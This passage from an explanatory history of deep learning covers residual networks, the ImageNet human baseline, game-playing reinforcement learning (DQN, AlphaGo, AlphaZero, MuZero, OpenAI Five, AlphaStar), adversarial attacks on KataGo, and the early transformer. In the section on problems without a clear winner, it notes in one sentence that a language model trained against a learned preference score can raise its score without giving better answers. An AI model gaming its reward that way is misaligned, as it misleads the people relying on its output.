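The layers now learn only F, the difference between the desired output and the input. If the best output for an input of 3 is 3.1, F should be 0.1. If the block should leave its input unchanged, its weights can be zero, whereas plain layers would have to reproduce their input exactly through several rounds of weighting and rectification. The connection has no parameters, so the two 34-layer networks in the table have the same number of weights.

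Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were what made their deep plain networks, which had no skip connections, hard to train. Batch normalisation already kept signals from vanishing in both directions, and training three times as long didn't help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the cause open. However, a common explanation for why skip connections work is that they prevent vanishing gradients, since adding a block's input to its output gives the error signal a route back that no weight can shrink.

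The largest residual network for ImageNet had 152 layers but needed less computation per image than VGG. Six residual networks combined won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%. Adding layers didn't always help on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network, probably because it overfit. Earlier in 2015, Schmidhuber and two colleagues had published "highway networks", which also have skip connections, with trainable gates that control how much of the input passes around a layer.

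The next table gives top-5 errors for systems trained without outside data. Some single-network figures come from validation images rather than the test set.

| Year | System | One network | Several networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 2014 | VGG | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Inception with batch normalisation | 5.8% | 4.8% |
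| 2015 | Residual networks | 4.5% | 3.6% |

### The human error rate

Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that their system, with an error rate of 4.82%, was more accurate than human raters. A Microsoft team that included Kaiming He had reported an error rate of 4.94% in the same month, in a paper with "surpassing human-level performance" in its title. Both teams were comparing their results with a human error rate of about 5.1%.

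The ImageNet contest organisers estimated human error by testing two people. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing five categories for each image from a list of 1,000 with 13 example pictures per category. This person's error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%.

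Even for that one person, an error rate measured on 1,500 images has a margin of about 1.1 points either way. Errors of 4.94% and 4.82% therefore cannot be distinguished from the human result, and only the residual networks' 3.57% is clearly lower. The comparison also depends on which skills the test measures. ImageNet has more than 120 kinds of dog, and failure to tell apart similar breeds or species accounted for 37% of the first person's mistakes. Another 24% came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, photo filters, drawings and toys, which people handle easily. Beating 5.1% meant doing better than a well-practised amateur at sorting photographs into an unusual set of categories, which is a much narrower task than human vision as a whole.

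### Data, hardware or design

Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit for AlexNet to data and computing power. In 2012 they expected that faster graphics cards and bigger datasets alone would improve their results. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, they wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because there was too little labelled data and computing power. In the epilogue, they credited the pioneers of convolutional networks but called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, said in 2024 that three fundamental elements of modern AI had come together in AlexNet for the first time.

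The measurements in the AlexNet paper mostly fit this view. Using two graphics cards cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a smaller network on one card, a gain due as much to hardware as to design. Rescaling each unit's output by the activity in neighbouring maps cut the error by another 1.2 points, and letting the pooling windows overlap cut it by 0.3. These gains add up to 2.7 of the 8 points between a single AlexNet and the runner-up, and Simonyan and Zisserman later found that the rescaling didn't improve their own networks. But design may deserve more credit than these figures suggest, because the paper gives no error rates for AlexNet without rectified units or dropout.

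The strongest evidence for the importance of data is that similar networks were already running on graphics cards before AlexNet. Cireşan's group won four image competitions with convolutional networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but on smaller datasets, and most of the field did not switch to such networks until one won on ImageNet. Graphics cards were still essential, because AlexNet's training would have taken seven to eleven months on an ordinary processor, based on the forty- to sixtyfold speed-ups that Cireşan's group measured.

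After 2012, design accounted for more of the progress. Szegedy and colleagues attribute most of the gains up to 2014 to new ideas and better architectures, and point out that GoogLeNet was far more accurate than AlexNet with a fraction of the parameters and no new data. This somewhat overstates the role of design, because VGG came within 0.7 points of GoogLeNet with few new ideas and about twenty times as many parameters. The residual network is clearer evidence, since adding skip connections lowered the first-guess error of a 34-layer network by 3.5 points with the same data, depth and number of weights.

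### Convolutional networks in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020 image recognition has used transformers as well as convolutional networks. The transformer is a 2017 design, first used for text, that lets every part of the input draw directly on every other part. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a text transformer processes words. In 2020 a Google team found that it scored a few percentage points lower than residual networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, but higher after pretraining on 300 million images. This is probably partly because a transformer has to learn from data much of what is built into a convolutional network. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that large convolutional networks matched vision transformers when trained with similar amounts of compute.

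By 2025 transformers were the usual choice for the largest image models and for models that combine images with text, while convolutional networks remained common where memory or speed was limited. For DINOv3, released in August 2025, Meta trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters and used it to train smaller models, some of them convolutional.

ImageNet is no longer much help in choosing between the two designs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated its validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Correcting them raised the accuracy of models trained on labelled images by up to 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead on the old labels is weak evidence that one design recognises objects better.

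## 2013 to 2020: Systems that learn to play games

Image classifiers learn from examples labeled with the right answer, but game players rarely get such clear feedback, because a bad move may not lose them the game until fifty moves later. Between 2013 and 2020, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco trained deep networks on game scores and results, in some cases without any human examples. Their programs beat leading human players at Go and two complex video games, though later tests found a weakness in the strongest Go programs that a person could exploit without a computer's help.

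### Reinforcement learning and Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a situation, or state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the change in score. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, ten points that arrive two steps late count for 8.1.

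Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates were perfect, each would equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. Q-learning therefore moves the estimate towards that sum after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 5. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2.35. Over many games, the value of a late reward spreads back to the earlier actions that led to it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, because it might otherwise never find a better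 action.

A table of Q estimates is impractical when every possible screen is a different state, so a network has to estimate Q instead. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a network with one hidden layer, learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players. Similar attempts at chess, Go and draughts did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Other researchers showed that Q-learning with a neural network could make its estimates of Q grow without limit.

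### Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues returned to the idea in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), using a convolutional network they called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input was the last four screens of an Atari 2600 game, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The screens were converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The network had one output for each joystick action and about 680,000 weights, roughly 1% as many as AlexNet. Training minimised the square of the bracketed term in the update rule above.

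Training was difficult mainly because successive screens are nearly identical and the network's own choices determine which screens come next. If its estimates favour moving left, almost all the new examples come from the left of the screen, and the estimates can diverge. DeepMind's team stored the last million steps in a replay memory and trained the network on 32 random steps at a time. This mixed old behaviour with new and allowed each step to be used in many updates.

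*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the same network design and almost the same settings for seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where the network had to see the screen at a different rate because the lasers blinked in step with the skipped frames. The human scores in this table come from an expert who had played each game for about two hours. The last column uses the formula in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, which sets random play at 0% and the human at 100%.

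| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The last column averages 143%, but the network beat the human in only three games, and its median result was about half the human score. Breakout alone accounts for most of the average. The human score for Breakout was also low, since skilled players have reached the game's maximum of 864 points.

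In 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. The new version computed its targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed only occasionally, so that the targets didn't shift with every update. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 games and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. Without replay, its average score in Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

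The 2015 system scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any reward, and random exploration almost never gets that far. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a few such games stayed difficult until a 2020 system succeeded on 57 games. That system, DeepMind's Agent57, used a separate controller to decide how much to explore in each game.

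### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are around 10^360 possible sequences of moves, compared with 10^123 in chess. Positions are also hard to judge by simple rules such as counting pieces. Before 2015, the best programs judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and had reached strong amateur level.

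*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo from several networks, trained one after another.

The first was a policy network, which gives a probability to every legal move. It had 13 layers and learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions played on an internet Go server. Its best version predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much simpler predictor that was right 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

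Predicting human moves isn't the same as winning, so the second stage improved a copy of the policy network by self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting to a single opponent. After each game, training changed the weights ρ in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a|s)/∂ρ,

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every move in a won game became more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. Many good moves occur in lost games, but over 1.28 million games the errors largely cancel. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead at all, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, where the best earlier network of this kind had won 11%.

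The third stage trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When the team used whole human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

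During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts by Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations, each with four steps:

1. From the current position, follow the moves with the highest Q + u until the simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried.
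2. Add the new position to the tree once simulations have reached it often enough, and use the policy network to give each of its moves a prior probability P.
3. Evaluate the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end.
4. Update Q and the visit count N for every move along the path.

The bonus is u = cP√(total visits)/(1 + N), where c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and there are two moves. Move A has Q = 0.30, P = 0.5 and 15 visits, and move B has Q = 0.20, P = 0.25 and one visit. Q + u is 0.30 + 0.125 = 0.425 for A and 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 for B, so the next simulation tries B. If B still has Q = 0.20 after seven visits, its total falls to 0.35 and A is ahead again. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

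Surprisingly, the policy network trained on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one. Games from the self-play network were still better for training the value network.

AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, which many had thought was at least a decade away. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less thinking time.

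Fan Hui held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks. In Seoul in March 2016, a version of AlphaGo with larger networks beat a stronger player, Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, then beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017.

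### AlphaGo Zero and learning from search

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike its predecessors, learned Go without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single residual network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the expected result v. The team gave the network the rules and started it from random weights.

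Its training relies on the fact that search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. For each move in a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations guided by the current network, without any fast games to the end. The share of visits that each move received became a set of search probabilities, π. The network then learned to predict both π and the eventual winner z by minimising

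l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. Suppose three moves receive 800, 600 and 200 visits, so π is 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the second term is 1.34. It would fall to its minimum of 0.97 if the network matched the search. If the network predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, the first term adds 0.64. A better network guides the next search to better moves, which become the new targets.

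After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol and won them all. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo it beat 100–0 differed in much more than their data, so the score does not prove that human knowledge had been holding AlphaGo back, though it is often taken as proof. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the version that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and the larger AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master used the new network and training method but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs, so most of the improvement, 1,119 points out of 1,446, came without giving up human data. In a separate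 test with fixed training games, Silver and colleagues found that residual connections added over 600 points and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A network of the same design that learned only to imitate humans predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Search was still essential to the finished program. Without looking ahead, the larger network rated 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

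### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It predicted the expected result of a game instead of the chance of winning, so that it could handle draws. It also did not use the rotated and mirrored copies of each position that AlphaGo Zero had used in training and search, since these were specific to Go. Nearly all the settings were the same for the three games, but each game needed its own network, trained from scratch.

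Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In that time, it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported AlphaZero's first published match against Stockfish, which ended with 28 wins for AlphaZero, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move, which prevented it from spending more time on harder positions. The final paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported 1,000 games with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. With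 draws counted as half a point, its score fell from 64% to 57%, so the earlier conditions had favored it, but it was still clearly stronger. It also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces those rules with a learned model. One function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts the best move and the expected result, as in AlphaZero.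 The search then runs entirely on hidden states.

In training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead, and the loss adds up its errors in reward, result and move choice at each step. The hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. In a driving game, for example, it can leave out scenery that has no effect on the score. MuZero is given the legal moves in the actual position, but not in positions reached during the search.

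MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier system. More search improved the Atari scores only slightly, much less than it improved play in Go, and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, possibly because the learned model was less accurate.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

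In board games such as chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only part of the map, act continuously, and can make many thousands of decisions in a match. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army.

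| System | Results | Restrictions | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 2–0 against OG, the reigning world champions; 7,215 wins and 42 losses in public games | 17 of 117 characters; no items that let a player control several units | 10 months; about 45,000 years of play |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 to January 2019 | 10–1 against the professionals TLO and MaNa | One of three factions; one map; in the ten wins, a view of the whole map without moving the camera | 14 days; up to 200 years of play per agent |
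| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of active players online | All three factions; a camera view and a limit on the rate of actions | 44 days |

OpenAI Five started from random weights and played mostly against its current self and sometimes against older versions. It received the game state as a list of numbers rather than reading the screen. Its training took roughly 7 × 10^22 operations, more than 100,000 times as many as AlexNet's. An earlier version lost both its games against professionals in August 2018. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists both the match against OG and the public event, OpenAI Arena, among the project's tests against humans. The public event was in one way more demanding, because thousands of players had four days to look for weaknesses, and a few teams found ways to win repeatedly.

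AlphaStar had advantages in its early matches. TLO normally played a different faction from the one he had to use, and MaNa won the only game in which AlphaStar had to move the camera as a human does. The October version played under fairer conditions and reached Grandmaster, the top league, though this is a lower standard than beating the world champion.

AlphaStar also began by imitating human games. Plain self-play is risky in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents, including some called exploiters that trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The main agents then learned to defend against them.

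### What "superhuman" meant

The Atari programs were compared with a tester who had practised briefly. The Go, chess and Dota programs played champions or champion programs, a much stronger standard, but their results were still averages against opponents who were trying to play well. A program could pass either test and still have a weakness that ordinary opponents never exposed.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a search for such weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play along the lines of AlphaGo Zero. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but was not a strong player in general.

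The attacking program's most effective method starts with a small group of its stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring. The program then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to prevent its capture. Letting KataGo search longer helped surprisingly little, since the attack could work even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. The weakness was not limited to KataGo, since one of the researchers learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

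KataGo's developer began adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this wasn't enough to stop them. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. These win rates were lower than those against the original program, so the extra training made attacks harder, but humans can easily handle all of these positions. Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

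None of this undoes the results against human champions. KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. But "superhuman" described only its usual level of play. Self-play corrected only the mistakes that led to losses in KataGo's games against itself, and rings of this kind seldom arose in those games. AlphaStar's exploiters addressed the same problem during training, although they too could find only the kinds of weaknesses they happened to try.

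### Problems without a clear winner

Self-play works best when two players have exactly opposed interests, simulating games takes little compute and the rules determine who won. As the player improves, so does its opponent, which keeps the task at about the right difficulty. Many of these advantages are lost when players also need to cooperate. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent purely by self-play to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. They found that its conventions worked well only with copies of itself, and that it did badly among agents that followed human conventions.

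Unlike a game, writing an essay has no winner. For such tasks, developers of language models (networks trained to predict text) often use a second network, trained on human preferences, to score the answers. The score replaces the result of the game, but it only estimates quality, and a model can learn to score higher without giving better answers.

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go because a computer can check many answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on such problems without worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely. If two answers out of eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. This is close to AlphaGo's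 second stage, with a correct answer in place of a win. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1-Zero did not use self-play in the strict sense, because it had no opponent and people supplied the problems. Despite its name, it resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, since it began with a network that had already learned from a large amount of human writing. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but could not make it work at scale. There are far more ways to continue a text than a game of Go, and the company struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers.

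DeepMind's AlphaProof kept more of AlphaZero's method. It searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and learned from the proofs it found. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean.

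## 2013 to 2019: Language models and the transformer

A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. In 2013 the best neural language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. By 2019 most leading models were transformers, a design that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017. In 2019 a transformer trained only to predict the next word could also answer some questions and crudely summarise articles.

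### Predicting the next word

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The loss is the same as in image classification, with the next word as the correct answer. Nobody has to label the text, so any text can serve as training data. Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and their geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

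For a long time, language models usually relied on counting word sequences. An n-gram model estimates the chance of "slept" after "the cat" from how often the three words occur together in a large collection of text. It treats every word as a separate symbol, so examples of "the cat slept" don't help it estimate the chance of "slept" after "the dog".

### Word vectors

A neural language model instead represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about "cat" partly carries over to "dog". Bengio and three colleagues described such a model in 2003, but these networks were slow to train. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) made training much faster by removing the hidden layer, which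 left little more than the vectors. Their skip-gram model uses one word to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. A second model averages the vectors of the four words on each side of a word to predict that word.

Differences between the vectors turned out to reflect relationships between words. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", one computes king − man + woman and finds the word with the nearest vector, which is "queen". In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, if king is (0.9, 0.1), man is (0.1, 0.1) and woman is (0.1, 0.9), the result is (0.9, 0.9). Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning on their own.

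Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 word-analogy questions. Skip-gram vectors trained on 320 million words scored 55% on the questions about meaning and 59% on those about grammar. Vectors from a recurrent network, which took eight weeks to train on the same words, scored 9% and 36%. Larger skip-gram vectors trained on 6 billion words scored 65.6% on the full set. The famous examples make the method look more reliable than it was. The search excluded the three words in the question as possible answers, and only about 60% of the answers in the published table of examples were exactly right. One of the wrong answers gave "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium.

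Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) point out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that word vectors also don't capture word order, and that the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" can't easily be combined to represent the airline Air Canada. Each word has a single vector, so "bank" has the same one in "river bank" and "bank loan".

### Recurrent networks and translation

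A recurrent network takes order into account by updating a hidden state after every word:

h_t = sigmoid(Wx_t + Uh_{t−1}).

Here x_t is the vector of the current word, h_{t−1} is the previous state, and W and U are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. In principle, the state can carry information from the first word to the last. But in training, the error signal must pass back through every step, so a 30-word sentence behaves like a 30-layer network and the gradient tends to vanish. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory (LSTM), which reduces this problem by using memory cells that change mostly by addition, controlled by trainable gates. Residual networks later used addition in a similar way.

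In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated English into French with two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, read the English sentence and ended in a state of 8,000 numbers. The second, the decoder, received only those numbers from the encoder and wrote the French sentence one word at a time, using each word as its next input. Together, the two LSTMs had 384 million parameters and took about ten days to train on eight graphics cards.

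The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Five of these networks combined scored 34.8. A phrase-based system, which assembles translations from a table of matching phrases, scored 33.3, and the best system of any kind scored 37.0.

### Attention

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing every sentence into a state of fixed size was a bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate vector h_j for each source word j, computed by one recurrent network reading forwards and another reading backwards. Before writing word i, the decoder scored every source word, turned the scores into weights and took a weighted average:

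- e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j)
- α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)
- c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here s_{i−1} is the decoder's current state and a is a small network trained together with the rest of the model. The middle step, softmax, turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This method, called attention, gives the decoder a new summary of the source sentence, c_i, for each word it writes.

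Bahdanau and colleagues trained two English-to-French translation networks on sentences of up to 50 words. The network without attention scored 17.82 BLEU, and the one with attention scored 26.75. The difference was clearest on long sentences. Near the end of one long sentence, the network without attention translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" as "son état de santé" (his state of health). The attention weights also showed which source words the decoder was using. For "European Economic Area", it used "Area" first, to produce "zone", then "Economic" and then "European".

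The bottleneck was less severe than this comparison suggests. Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English words in reverse order, which put the beginning of the English sentence next to the beginning of the French one. This raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, and the network then translated long sentences well. The attention network reached only 28.45 even after longer training, though it was smaller and had a vocabulary of 30,000 French words instead of 80,000. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) gives better evidence of what attention contributed, because it reports the effect of each successive improvement for English to German. Reversing the source added 1.3 points, dropout added 1.4, and attention added a further 2.8, so attention provided a benefit that reversing the words did not.

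### How the transformer works

A recurrent network, with or without attention, must finish processing one word before it can start the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and used attention to connect words instead. The paper's transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of 512 numbers. Self-attention then updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens in the same sentence.

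To do this, the network multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights, which produces a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with every key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V,

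where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Take the three tokens "the cat slept", with keys of four numbers, so that √d_k = 2. Suppose the query of "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |

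The third column is the sum of the products of matching entries, which for "cat" is 2 × 2 = 4. The softmax of 0, 2 and 1 is 1/11.1, 7.4/11.1 and 2.7/11.1. The output for "slept" is 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2), or about (2.75, 0.58). Most of this output comes from "cat", so the vector for "slept" now includes information about what slept. The other two tokens go through the same calculation with their own queries.

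Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Without it, "cat" would get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.67. The effect grows with the length of the keys, because the dot product of a query and a key has a variance of d_k if their entries are independent with a variance of 1. With the 64 entries that Vaswani and colleagues used, unscaled scores would typically have a magnitude of around 8. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token and, like a sigmoid on its flat part, pass back almost no gradient.

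One set of attention weights can mix the tokens in only one way, so each layer runs eight attention calculations, or heads, in parallel. Each head has its own tables for queries, keys and values and works with 64 numbers per token, so the eight together need about as much computation as one head with 512. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more table of weights. In the trained network, some heads linked "making" with the distant words "more difficult", and others seemed to connect "its" with the noun it referred to. A model with one head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the model with eight, and a model with 32 heads also scored slightly lower.

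After attention, a small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 rectified linear units processes each token separately. Attention and this network each have a skip connection around them, as in a residual network, followed by a normalisation step. The encoder is a stack of six such layers. The decoder also has six layers, but its self-attention hides later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each decoder layer also has a second attention step, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder, and serves the same purpose as attention in the 2014 system.

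Nothing so far depends on word order, and self-attention alone would give "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The transformer therefore adds a positional encoding to each token's vector at the start:

- PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos/10000^(2i/512))
- PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos/10000^(2i/512))

The first two numbers in the position vector are (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. Each later pair changes more slowly than the one before, so together the pairs mark both fine and coarse position, a little like the hands of a clock. Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines partly because they hoped the network would handle longer sentences than it had seen in training. Position vectors learned from data worked almost equally well.

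### Parallel training and the translation results

A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one, so a sentence of 50 words takes 50 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. A transformer layer handles all 50 words at once through a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do best. Even the decoder can work this way during training, because the correct translation is already available and the network only has to hide the later words. The trained system still generates its translation one token at a time. A transformer layer also connects any two words in a single step, whereas a recurrent network has to pass the signal through every word between them.

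Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. For n tokens with vectors of d numbers, it takes on the order of n²d operations, while a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 tokens, but about ten times as many for 5,000.

The table gives BLEU scores on a standard test from 2014 and estimates of the number of operations used in training. Vaswani and colleagues estimated their own compute figures from training time, the number of chips and the speed of each chip.

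| System | English–German | English–French | Compute, German | Compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
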